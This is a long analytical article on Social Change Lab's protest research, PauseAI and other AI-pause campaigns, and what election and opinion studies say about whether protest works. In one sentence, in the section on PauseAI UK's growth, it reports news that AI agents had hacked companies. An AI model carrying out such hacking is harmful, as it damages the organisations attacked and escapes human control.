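# James Ozden's protest research and the campaign to pause AI

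## James Ozden, Social Change Lab and the first AI protests

James Ozden (also spelled Özden) is a former climate and animal-rights organiser. He founded Social Change Lab, a UK nonprofit that studies what protest movements achieve, to find out whether protest helps with climate change and the treatment of animals. Its findings have since become part of a debate over whether people who fear artificial intelligence should protest, and whether protests could help bring about a pause in training more capable AI systems. PauseAI, the group most closely tied to that demand, wants an international pause that lasts until developers have shown that their systems are safe. Its main concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

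### From Extinction Rebellion to Social Change Lab

Ozden was an activist before he became a researcher, and he went on to study tactics he had helped to plan. His profile on the EA Forum lists his earlier roles. The forum is the main online forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. He worked in the strategy team of Extinction Rebellion UK, the climate group known for blockading London streets, and was director and strategy lead of its animal-advocacy counterpart, Animal Rebellion. In 2021 he took a course for would-be charity founders at Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that applies EA principles to starting nonprofits. In *James Ozden*, an interview for the British newspaper the Morning Star, Sinclair says the Lab was founded the same year and describes its research as both informing and drawing on the strategy of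 the movement around Extinction Rebellion.

In its first EA Forum post, in early 2022, Social Change Lab said it would study whether protest should play a larger or smaller role in climate and animal work. Ozden was then working with Sam Glover, a recent politics graduate whose master's thesis used Twitter data to study how legislators react to Eurosceptic pressure in their constituencies. Their grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund ran until the middle of the year, and they wrote that they did not plan to continue if the work proved less useful than they hoped. They had also interviewed grantmakers at eight EA institutions, who disagreed a fair bit about what kind of protest research would be worthwhile.

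The post included a preliminary estimate that Extinction Rebellion might have prevented 16 tons of greenhouse gas emissions for every pound it spent, which would make it 12 times as effective as the Clean Air Task Force, the climate charity that EA evaluators then rated highest. The Lab rightly called this far from conclusive. Extinction Rebellion's protests had coincided with a rise in the salience of climate change (its prominence in people's minds, the media and politics), but the post acknowledged that this could not show the protests had caused the rise. Without a causal link, the emissions prevented per pound cannot be calculated.

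In the post's only sentence on existential risks, Ozden and Glover wrote that they were also considering, "whilst more speculative", whether protest could help with these risks, pandemic prevention and immigration reform. They did not single out AI. Their review of the academic literature on protest outcomes, which AI campaigners later used, came out later in 2022 and concerned protest in general.

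Ozden has said little in public about AI protest. When he discusses AI on the forum, he writes about farming. He doubts that AI will transform agriculture within months or years, because food habits are cultural and new products need human tasters, and he expects the meat industry to gain from AI at least as much as its opponents do. This focus fits his career, as he is now Director of Philanthropy at Mobius, a family foundation in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he makes grants in animal advocacy.

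Ozden's successors carried out the Lab's AI work. The current director, a former head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam, described the team in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors. The proposal lists Markus Ostarek as director of research, Cathy Rogers as senior researcher, and Ozden as founder and adviser. Under this team, the Lab published a report on the AI safety movement in 2025, an opinion piece that June on what the movement could learn from history, and an experiment in 2026 on which messages about AI move people to act.

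The proposal is based on what the director calls a "mobilization gap". Polls find that majorities are worried about AI and favour stronger regulation, but few of those people act on their concern by, for example, signing a petition, joining a group or marching. The director asked for $52,750 to study how to close the gap. The study would use message tests in the US and UK, comparisons with earlier campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, and interviews with 20 to 30 movement leaders, funders and advocates. The director described existing research on AI mobilisation as virtually nil. Applicants for funding have an incentive to describe their field as empty, but others had already said much the same about this one.

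### PauseAI and the missing constituency

PauseAI began in 2023. By February 2026 it was active in more than 14 countries, according to its press release (PauseAI, 2026), and had settled on a public demand for a global pause on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, followed by binding international rules. It rules out illegal action, unlike Extinction Rebellion, which became known for civil disobedience.

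PauseAI's case for building a movement starts from the fact that experts have briefed politicians on extinction risk, often persuasively, and very little has followed. Its leaders explain this with an imagined meeting in which a policy specialist briefs a member of the European Parliament. She listens and mostly believes what she hears, but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital, set her against an industry that her own government is courting, and put her ahead of colleagues who would rather wait. None of her voters has written to her about it. If her constituents had spent the previous six months telling her that they care about AI and will remember it at the next election, she would have enough political support to act on the same briefing.

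In the first version, the politician has no constituency, meaning an organised body of voters whose support she can win or lose over the issue. PauseAI says it encountered this problem at a conference it held in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian MEP, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, because it is one politician's remark and she may have been declining politely rather than describing her incentives accurately. The argument also depends on public pressure outweighing the commercial and geopolitical reasons for carrying on, which the story of the imagined MEP assumes.

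PauseAI says a pause needs more than pressure: it needs a visible public mandate, agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course, political will in several major powers, a technical and legal framework ready for use, and the capacity to turn a sudden shock into political action. The group mostly leaves persuading elites and drafting rules to experts and policy organisations, and sees the rest as its own job.

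Four groups in this field have names that are easy to confuse. PauseAI US shares a name and a demand with the international PauseAI, but it is a separate organisation with its own approach and its own leadership, under Holly Elmore. Stop AI favours disruptive action outside ordinary civil channels, which PauseAI rules out. Stop The AI Race, also a separate group, has organised marches in San Francisco.

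### Protest research meets the inside game

These groups were trying to change a field that had mostly worked through private access. Campaigners call that approach the inside game, which seeks change through experts and officials, while the outside game puts public pressure on those officials. In 2023 the inside game seemed to be going well. *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, a study from that year, noted that Ian Hogarth, chair of the British government's AI taskforce, had written about extinction risk in the Financial Times, and that several leading US senators on AI policy had staff whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned grantmaker. Even so, according to the study, it was unclear whether any policymaker supported a pause, and the lack of political allies was the main obstacle, outweighing the reasons for optimism.

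PauseAI argues that it can overcome its lack of political allies by building a constituency, because allies will come once there are voters to reward them. *Go Mobilize* only partly supports this argument. Its main case is the European campaign against GM crops, which succeeded in the late 1990s, but those campaigners already had sympathetic parties in several national governments.

The study was also an early attempt to apply the history of protest to AI, and its author complained that almost no research on the subject existed. The author had spent 70 to 80 hours on the GM literature and surveyed six historians, but had spent only about ten more hours on social mobilisation and its implications for AI. The author also disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

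In *Do Protests Work?* (April 2025), Michael Dickens re-examined the studies behind Ozden and Glover's 2022 review for Social Change Lab and judged its core claims sound but some of its evidence overstated. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US the year before and admitted that he would prefer to find that protests work.

Elmore, the most prominent protest organiser in American AI safety, was even franker in her reply to him. She wrote that she would not have taken it to heart if the studies had found either little effect or a huge one. She thinks there are too few historical cases to control for everything that matters, and that the studies define success too narrowly. She organises protests because they supplied a "missing mood" in the discussion of AI safety, because turning up takes effort and is therefore a believable sign of commitment, and because protests can shift the Overton window,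 the range of policies that public debate treats as acceptable. So research like the Lab's could lead her to adjust her strategy, but it was not the basis for it.

That strategy has won over some people who expected to dislike it. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is an attendee's account of a conference for pause campaigners that combined sign-making and a protest with training in how to lobby. The attendee found the emphasis on nonviolence, the Overton window and a treaty more reasonable than expected. Protest groups soon take up lobbying too, and local organisers at the conference swapped methods for following up repeatedly with their elected representatives.

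### From two people to about a thousand

The first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, consisted of two people. Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that he was the only person who joined the organiser, Alistair Stewart. In May that year, only a handful of demonstrators met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, when he spoke at University College London, but many news outlets covered them, partly because Altman was touring the world and had met the prime minister the day before. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another early group, reported coordinated protests in several countries on 21 October and announced one for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was about to host an AI summit.

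Growth was slow after that. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. The next large one, on 28 February 2026, went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and PauseAI said more than 300. The co-organiser, Pull the Plug, gave a figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion assembly after the march.

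Marches in San Francisco were of a similar size. Trazzi (2026), an organiser, forecast in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that about 140 people would come on 21 March and about 200 on 11 July. Sloan's eyewitness account of the July march, *Stop AI march*, puts the crowd in the "low hundreds". The marchers' demand was narrower than PauseAI's treaty. They wanted the heads of the AI companies to commit to stop building more powerful models if every other major company, and China, did the same.

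In September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within about two weeks, Foot reported, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and after warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller, who had watched three years of steady growth, said it had "all completely changed" in a week. As far as anyone can tell, the surge came from the news rather than a march. PauseAI can fairly say it had an organisation ready for the newcomers, but the episode makes it harder to treat rising turnout as a measure of how well the earlier protests had worked.

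On 21 November about a thousand people marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street in support of PauseAI UK's demand for a treaty. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (CiudadCCS) and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) both give this figure. By PauseAI's own reckoning it was the group's largest rally, and it was more than three times the size of February's. Even on the lowest reading of the "tens of thousands" of sign-ups in September, about twenty people had signed up for each one who marched, which gives a rough idea of the mobilisation gap.

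The most recent march took the same route on 5 December and drew hundreds. Pull the Plug organised it with Extinction Rebellion, Ozden's old organisation. A co-founder of Extinction Rebellion had helped to set up Pull the Plug a year earlier. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but the demands were for state control of AI and of data-centre growth. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage among its reasons for marching, but did not mention extinction or a pause. February's crowd had been just as mixed. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators angry about AI companies taking their work, and heard more about data centres and water than about that week's AI news. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Trazzi quotes, expected about half of the July marchers in San Francisco to come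 from groups opposed to data centres. Turnout at these events is therefore a more reliable measure of opposition to the AI industry than of support for a pause.

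## What election and opinion studies show about protest

Social Change Lab's case for protest rests mainly on a review of academic studies that James Ozden and Sam Glover first summarised in March 2022 and expanded later that year. In *Initial research on social movements & protest*, Ozden and Glover (2022) concluded that nonviolent protest probably changes public opinion, voting, media coverage and policy, though not by much. In natural experiments, which use chance events such as rain in place of random assignment, protests shifted opinion and votes by roughly 2–5 per cent. In true experiments, effects ranged from zero to more than 5 per cent.

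The reviewers did not search the literature systematically. They ran keyword searches, went through the publication lists of academics they came across, and asked five researchers which papers mattered most. They left out protests from before the 1960s and campaigns to overthrow governments. In *How effective are protests?*, Ozden said that this review and a companion review of what makes protests succeed together covered more than 60 studies. He described both as first drafts that experts had yet to comment on.

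Ozden and Glover graded their confidence in each finding by the number of studies that supported it. Up to two studies, or mixed evidence, earned a low grade, three to six a medium one, and seven or more a strong one. They had strong confidence that protest can have significant short-term effects and that it can work in North America and Western Europe, and medium confidence that it can influence voting, public opinion and media coverage. They had low confidence in its effects on policy and policymakers' beliefs, in any long-term effects, and in its effects in the Global South, where they found very little research. A campaign for an international treaty needs a change in policy, so it depends on one of the low-confidence findings.

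When the Lab published its full report, a critic on the EA Forum objected that counting supportive studies is not the same as weighing them. Suppose researchers ran a thousand studies of a tactic that does nothing. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 of them would find an effect by luck, and the Lab's rule would turn those 50 into strong evidence. Ozden replied that the fault was in the wording. He and Glover had looked for papers on both sides, he wrote, and had meant the share of papers that supported a claim. On voting they had found five sound studies, four clearly positive and one positive only in some settings, and he put the odds of five false positives in a row at 0.0003 per cent. (The sum is 0.05 to the fifth power, and the answer is really a tenth of that.)

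The reply addresses the thousand hypothetical studies, but not real studies that found no effect and were never published. Ozden accepted that publication bias probably played some part. Reporting a share of studies also gives weak and strong studies equal weight. After the exchange, the critic trusted parts of the work somewhat more but still thought its conclusions were overconfident.

### Rain in place of an experiment

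Protests tend to happen where people already agree with the protesters. If a county holds a large rally and then votes the way the protesters wanted, the rally may have changed minds, or it may only have shown what people there already thought. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues used the weather to separate these explanations in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013).

They studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held its first national day of rallies on 15 April 2009. That was the deadline for filing tax returns, so organisers could not move the rallies to suit the weather forecast. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people turned out at more than 500 rallies.

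The researchers divided 2,758 counties into 588 that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day and 2,170 that had less. Because wet places may differ politically from dry ones, they compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain in April, leaving only chance to determine which of them got rain that day. As a check, they tested whether rain in April 2009 was associated with how a county had voted in November 2008. It was not, as one would expect if the rain was due to chance.

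On average 0.16 per cent of a county's population protested, and rain cut that by 0.082 percentage points, or roughly half. In the congressional elections of November 2010, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 points higher where it had stayed dry on the day of the protests. Dividing the gap in votes by the gap in attendance gives about 12.7 votes per protester with these rounded figures. The researchers' full calculation gives 12.59, with a standard error of 4.21.

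That division also assumes that rain affected votes only by changing how many people came. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may also have made those who did come less enthusiastic, or kept reporters away. If so, the 1.04 points still measure how much the Republicans lost when a rally was rained out, but 12.59 votes per protester is too high.

Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 independent comparisons, and a chance pattern can easily look like a real effect. To test for this, the researchers reran the analysis with the rain from 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no Tea Party rallies. On 3.7 per cent of these placebo dates, rain appeared to reduce the Republican vote share more than it did on the real date, and 9.1 per cent produced a larger effect in either direction. Under the standard formula, that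 second figure would be about 2.5 per cent, so the voting result is weaker than it first appears. The evidence is stronger when the researchers combine all their outcomes, because none of the placebo dates then shows as large a fall.

Those other outcomes matter for PauseAI's argument that politicians will act once they have a constituency behind them. In 2010, members of Congress from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote than members from rainy ones, out of 24 votes scored by a conservative group. Democratic incumbents in dry districts were also about nine percentage points more likely to retire. The Democratic vote hardly changed, which suggests that the rallies brought sympathisers to the polls more than they converted opponents. Madestam and colleagues think views changed as well, because people in dry districts were about six points more likely to strongly support the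 Tea Party.

Hungerman and Moorthy's *Every Day Is Earth Day* (2023) followed the effects of weather for much longer. In places with unusually bad weather on 22 April 1970, the first Earth Day, support for the environment was weaker 10 to 20 years later, particularly among people who had been of school age at the time. These places also had more carbon monoxide in the air and more congenital abnormalities in babies, although the University of Notre Dame's *Study of Earth Day at 50* describes the increase in abnormalities as small.

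This study passed its placebo tests more cleanly than the Tea Party study. Rain on Earth Day predicted birth defects a decade later, while rain on other days did not. The weak point is the claim that pollution connects rained-off demonstrations in 1970 with babies' health in the 1980s. Dickens noticed that only carbon monoxide changed clearly among the five pollutants Hungerman and Moorthy examined, and two moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected.

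### Dickens's re-examination

Michael Dickens, the PauseAI US donor who checked the Lab's review in 2025, considered only natural experiments with real-world outcomes. The Lab had relied on five studies of voting. He dropped two purely observational ones, on the Ku Klux Klan and on European elections, and added studies of Earth Day and the 2017 Women's March. The table gives the main estimate from each of the five natural experiments he used, as the difference in percentage points between places with good and bad weather.

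| Protest | Outcome | Estimate (standard error) | What Dickens did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.55 (0.69) | Kept |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of women candidates | +2.48 (0.64) | Kept |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for the environment | +0.90 (0.53) | Kept, as a stand-in for votes |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 (1.2) | Dropped |
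| Violent protests, 1960s | Democratic share of the white vote | −5.56 (2.48) | Analysed separately |

Dickens dropped the Black Lives Matter study because of its placebo tests. Klein Teeselink and Melios, who wrote it, had tested nine periods other than the weeks of the protests, and in six of them rain appeared to have a statistically significant effect on the 2020 presidential vote. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, about a month before the protests began, appeared to have nearly as large an effect as rain during the protests. They suggested that a wet June often follows a wet April, so the apparent effect of the earlier rain was really due to the later rain. Dickens was not confident of this explanation and, unlike the Lab, would not treat the study's result as causal. The explanation may be right, but his choice seems safer.

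The 1960s figure comes from Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protest. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of only the violent protests, which lost the Democrats votes among white people. For the nonviolent protests, he compared counties that had them with similar counties that didn't. The Lab wrote that this matching could "mimic an experiment". Dickens objected, correctly, that protests may have been more common in counties already moving towards the Democrats.

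Dickens then pooled the Tea Party and Women's March papers, the only ones that contained the numbers he needed. His preferred figure is 11.95, with a standard error of 4.00, which means that if another 1 per cent of the population protests, the side the protesters favour gains about 12 points of vote share. Pooling gives more weight to the more precise study, and about three-quarters of the weight here falls on the Women's March paper. Rain did not predict attendance at all in that study, so Larreboure and González had to use a combination of other weather measures selected by a statistical procedure. The outcome is votes for Republicans in the Tea Party paper but votes for women of either party in the Women's March paper.

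Dickens also tested how much unpublished studies that found no effect might matter, by adding one imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The average fell to 6.43, with a standard error of 4.01, and was no longer statistically significant. He thinks this test is deliberately harsh. Without the imaginary studies but with Black Lives Matter restored, the average is 7.89 and just reaches significance.

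His results depend even more on separating peaceful from violent protest. When he pooled both kinds, the gain in vote share was 1.06 points with a standard error of 0.78, a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.5 to 2.6, which is consistent with protest in general having no effect. Dickens defends the separation by arguing that chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap and that laboratory experiments show a difference in the same direction. This is reasonable, although all the evidence on violence in his pool comes from one study and, as he admits, he had not fixed his method in advance. PauseAI rules out illegal action, so the figures for peaceful protest are the relevant ones.

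Dickens ended up 90 per cent confident that protests work in certain contexts. This is a modest claim, and the Tea Party and Earth Day studies alone provide much of the evidence it needs. He found overstatements in the Lab's review, but he agreed with its "medium" grades and thought its "strong" ones defensible, though "medium" might have been better for those too.

Dickens did not assess the low grades because he thought no natural experiment had tested those claims. But the Tea Party study measured how legislators voted, and the Earth Day study measured opinion more than a decade later. So there is some good evidence on policy and on long-term effects, though only one study for each. The Earth Day result on attitudes is not statistically significant across all ages and is clear only among people who were under 20 in 1970. Dickens was suspicious of the European election study because it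 showed much the same pattern.

### Which protests get studied

All five of these natural experiments concern large, nationwide protests in the United States. In *Protests*, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared where 1.2 million protest events took place, across 218 countries, with where economists and political scientists study protest. The United States was among the most over-represented countries in the research, and Britain, where PauseAI has held its largest march, was among the most under-represented. Scholars also studied large, successful protests far more than the smaller and less successful majority.

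So the Lab's strong grade for "North America and Western Europe" rests on much better evidence for the first region than the second. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a German study by Valentin, which found that local protests by Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement, raised the Green Party's share of the vote. The fund supports climate protest and has an interest in such findings, but the result fits the American pattern. Supporters of Fridays for Future also had an obvious party to vote for.

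Ozden has acknowledged the problem of studying mostly famous movements. He called protest "massively hits-based", meaning that most grassroots groups achieve very little while a few change society dramatically. He did not think anyone could yet predict which ones would. If he is right, the average effect of the protests that scholars have studied overstates what a new movement is likely to achieve.

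### What 300 marchers are worth

If the Tea Party figure of 12.59 votes per protester applied to an AI march of 300 people, about the size of PauseAI's London march in February 2026, the march would bring in about 3,800 votes. The standard error of 4.21 gives a 95 per cent range of 4.3 to 20.8 votes per protester, or about 1,300 to 6,300 votes in all.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because another estimate in the Tea Party paper implies a lower total. Madestam and colleagues calculated that the rallies brought the Republicans 3.2 to 5.8 million votes nationwide. That is a little over seven votes per protester, which would mean about 2,200 votes for 300 marchers.

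None of these numbers is a forecast for an AI march, mainly because the votes in the Tea Party study were votes for the Republican Party. Someone who left a Tea Party rally angry about taxes knew which party to vote for in November 2010. PauseAI backs no party, so the votes of people it persuades may not go to any one candidate. Those voters may find no candidate who wants a pause, or may have to choose between two who both vaguely favour regulation.

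The size of a protest also matters. Counties that held a Tea Party rally averaged 815 protesters, so a rally of 300 would not have been tiny by comparison. But London has about nine million people, and a march there would need more than 14,000 to match the 0.16 per cent of the population who protested in the average county. Each Tea Party rally was also one of hundreds held on the same day, and a year and a half of local organising and fundraising followed. The 12.59 votes were the result of that whole campaign, so a single march on its own would presumably produce fewer.

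The estimate also describes protesters who stay at home when it rains. Madestam and colleagues point out that such people may be more moderate than the committed core and have more influence on those around them. If so, the average protester adds fewer than 12.59 votes, and each protester at a small march made up mostly of the committed would add fewer still.

Finally, many AI protests target companies, which voters could affect only by electing legislators willing to regulate them. The evidence that protests change how legislators vote is the one extra conservative vote per member that the Tea Party study found for 2010. Many of the bills they voted on would have passed or failed anyway.

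The Tea Party findings about the movement's own growth are the most likely to apply to PauseAI, because they do not depend on having a political party. Each additional protester in 2009 led to about 0.8 more protesters on the same date in 2010, and roughly every eleven additional protesters produced one more local organiser. PauseAI could track later turnout and new organisers after its own marches, but it would struggle to show that the marches caused any growth. The Tea Party study compared rainy counties with dry ones, and a march in one city does not allow that comparison.

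## Salience, the Overton window and the risk of backfire

Most of the argument about AI protest concerns its effects long before anyone votes. People who say protest works may mean that it draws attention to an issue, that it makes more moderate demands look acceptable, or that it wins support for the protesters' own demand. A protest can do one of these without the others. Social Change Lab has gathered evidence on all three, though mostly from British climate protests that were far more disruptive than PauseAI's marches.

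### Attention and what came after it

The evidence that protest draws attention is clearest for Insulate Britain, which Earthbound Report (2022) describes as a breakaway from Extinction Rebellion. On 13 September 2021 the group began blocking major roads to demand that the government insulate Britain's homes. Davis (2022), in *Just Stop Oil*, searched British newspapers and found that mentions of "insulation" doubled in the following months. He did not count "insulate", so the group's name could not inflate the figure.

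In February 2022 Insulate Britain announced that it had failed. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* calls that announcement premature, because Labour adopted home insulation as a policy in April and the government announced a £1 billion scheme in November. The fund had backed the group, so it has an interest in crediting the protests. Energy bills also soared that year, which gave any government a reason to insulate homes even without the protests. The newspaper count is decent evidence that the protests raised the salience of insulation, but there is little evidence that they changed policy beyond the fact that the policies came afterwards.

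Commons Library's *Making a scene and making sense* describes Lab research linking disruptive protests, including "illogical" ones, to higher donations to the groups behind them, partly because such protests get more media coverage.

### Disliking the protesters and rejecting the cause

In Waging Nonviolence (2022), Ozden argued that the public can dislike protesters without turning against their goals. Only turning against the goals counts as backfire. The Lab had looked for it in April that year, when Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new oil and gas projects, was blockading oil depots and Extinction Rebellion was also protesting. For *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, the Lab commissioned YouGov to survey about 2,000 people on each of 29 March, 9 April and 19 April.

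In the last survey, 56 per cent of people opposed the protests and 18 per cent supported them. Support for Just Stop Oil's goals, which the questions described without naming the group, averaged 4.61 before the protests and 4.67 after most of them, a difference well within the margin of error. The share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7 to 11.3 per cent, but the rise was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after the Lab corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.09).

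The Lab found no backfire, but its surveys also reflected everything else that happened between them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine dominated the news that spring. If the protests reduced support for the cause and other news restored it, average support would hardly change. A forum reader also suggested that a backlash might take longer to appear. The Lab replied that some sign of it should have appeared at the height of the disruption, but accepted that its surveys would have missed any backlash that came weeks later.

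The critic who had attacked the Lab's way of counting studies also suggested, in a comment on *Protest movements*, that the Lab's survey results might be explained entirely by people telling pollsters what sounds agreeable or respectable. That seems too strong, because a bias that stays the same in every survey cancels out when the Lab compares them. The objection applies only if a protest changes which answers people feel they ought to give, which might well happen when the protest gets heavy news coverage.

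Research on Extinction Rebellion's earlier protests is also mixed. According to the Lab, Kenward and Brick found larger effects than the Lab's own study did, including greater concern about climate change. *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?*, another before-and-after study, linked an Extinction Rebellion protest to less opposition to green behaviour and policy, but also to less willingness to pay extra for green products.

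Experiments avoid the problem of competing news because researchers randomly assign which protest each participant reads about. The best known are six by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues. Participants read about movements, from animal rights to anti-abortion, that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones such as blocking highways and vandalising property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and in five the bad impression also reduced support for its central cause. The researchers attributed this to readers thinking the actions immoral, feeling less connected to the protesters and no longer identifying with them. They called this the activist's dilemma, because the tactics that get a movement noticed can also reduce support for it.

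Davis thinks the second half of the dilemma is exaggerated. He kept the protest the same but changed how the news report described it, so that some readers thought worse of the protesters. Their support for the protesters' demands did not fall, and he says this held for several causes among British, American and Polish participants. This shows that people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause, but it doesn't rule out harm from a more extreme protest, because Davis varied the coverage while Feinberg's team varied the protest itself.

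Later experiments that varied the protest have produced conflicting results. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. Blockades and spray paint damaged the activists' image, but the researchers found no evidence of damage to the cause. Samples of that size could easily miss a small loss of support for the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment with 8,001 people in France that compared a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme actions caused larger losses.

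The study closest to what people actually read comes from Britain. For Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, the researchers collected every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They then compared 2,573 people who had each just read one article with 649 who had read none. The preliminary results give these changes, presumably in percentage points:

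| Outcome | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Names the environment as a top national problem | 13% | +13 |
| Supports three key environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 |
| Sees themselves as an environmentalist | 54% | −5 |

The jump in salience is the least impressive of the three, because anyone who has just read about the environment is likely to mention it. The other two work in opposite directions. Vandeweerdt and a co-author tentatively think that policy support matters more. Of twelve colleagues they asked, six agreed, one disagreed and five thought it too uncertain to call. No one knows whether the effect of one article fades by the next day or adds up over years, though British attitudes to the environment became less favourable over the whole period.

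Disruptive protest reliably makes the protesters less popular, while its effect on support for their cause is small and could go either way. Violence or serious damage makes it more likely that the cause will lose support. Experts are also divided. Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest* covered 120 academics. About half were people whose work the Lab already rated highly, and most of the rest were recommended by that first group. 69 per cent thought disruption could help a cause that already had high awareness and support, such as climate change, but they split 48 per cent to 42 on causes with little of either. 45 per cent agreed that disruptive climate protests cause a backfire effect. They largely agreed that protests work better when they target the institutions doing the harm, which would favour a protest outside an AI company over one that blocks a road.

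### The radical flank effect

A disruptive group could fail to win support for its own demand and still help more moderate groups that want something similar. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who named the radical flank effect, studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that white donors gave more to the moderate ones as radical action grew.

The Lab looked for the same effect in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil activists climbed the gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stopped traffic for most of a week. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November, three days before the protests began, and surveyed 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*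 (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), which Ozden co-authored, reported the results in Nature Sustainability. The Lab also published its own account, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*.

The researchers surveyed the same people twice, so they could compare changes in each person's awareness of Just Stop Oil with changes in their views of Friends of the Earth. Each one-point rise in awareness was associated with a rise of 0.14 points in identification with Friends of the Earth (standard error 0.05) and 0.09 points in support for it (standard error 0.03). Chance alone would rarely produce links this strong.

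The effect is small, however. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, because 87 per cent said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before the week began. Multiplying that rise by the two estimates gives gains of about 0.03 points in identification and 0.02 in support. The actual gains were 0.08 and 0.06, so greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for roughly a third of them. Social Change Lab also reported that the share of people supporting Friends of the Earth rose by 2.6 percentage points, equivalent to 1.75 million people, but most of that rise probably had other causes.

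One possible explanation for the radical flank effect is COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which opened on 6 November. The Lab attributes the rise in support for climate policies over the same fortnight largely to the summit. It argues that COP27 cannot explain the radical flank effect, because people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil became more favourable to Friends of the Earth but not more supportive of climate policy. This is a good argument, but it does not rule out an effect from the survey itself, in which respondents answered questions about a disruptive group and a respectable one side by side. The Lab concedes that this may have exaggerated the contrast between the two groups.

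The same finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes disruption will increase support for a policy. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.19). There were also signs of polarisation, with people who already viewed Friends of the Earth unfavourably becoming less supportive of climate policy and its admirers becoming more supportive, but the trend was too weak for the Lab to be sure of it.

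Other experiments suggest that the radical flank effect is plausible but unreliable. Simpson and colleagues found it in two online experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate, but the large French study did not. In *They’re going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, moderate climate activists gained support when they distanced themselves from the radicals. Moderates may therefore benefit from a radical flank mainly when the public can tell the two apart. This is a problem for AI groups, whose names are easy to confuse.

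### Does asking for a pause help the moderates?

Holly Elmore made the radical flank argument for AI in 2023, before she had any evidence from AI. She drew on her background in animal advocacy, where the Humane League campaigns against the meat company Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute celebrates Tyson's investment in meat alternatives. In her experience, radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to gain access. She expected pause campaigners to help AI safety specialists inside government and the companies in the same way, by making the specialists' proposals look modest beside a halt. She also thought a call for a pause would shift the burden of proof onto companies to show that their systems were safe.

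Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, thinks this reasoning relies too heavily on the window metaphor, which obscures the risk that a radical proposal can narrow the range of policies people will consider if it makes its allies look unreasonable. Policymakers in Washington have little time and judge ideas quickly by who else finds them credible. The most effective people he sees there look for small wins that reduce what they still have to ask for, instead of starting with the ideal policy and making concessions. He accepts that a movement might need both approaches and asks for systematic evidence.

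A respondent to Levin conceded that much of that evidence probably does not exist, but cited radical flank research and studies of anchoring, in which an extreme opening figure pulls later judgements towards it. The respondent also suggested that politicians may privately hold views they will voice only after someone else has. These are reasons to take Elmore seriously, but they do not answer Levin's point about officials. The radical flank studies measured what members of the public thought of a charity, and none of them tested officials.

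The research also concerns radical tactics, while the AI dispute is about a radical demand. Simpson's team tested the two separately and found that radical tactics, not a radical agenda, produced the effect. PauseAI combines an ambitious demand with lawful marches, nearly the reverse of what the studies found to work. Stop AI is more comparable to Just Stop Oil.

The public may not see a pause as radical. Elmore cited YouGov polls from 2023 in which 58 to 61 per cent of American adults supported one. In a more neutrally worded survey by Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation, 51 per cent supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it. If most people already find a pause reasonable, it cannot do much to make other proposals look moderate to them. It might still do so for politicians, who are Levin's audience, but there is less evidence about them than about other audiences.

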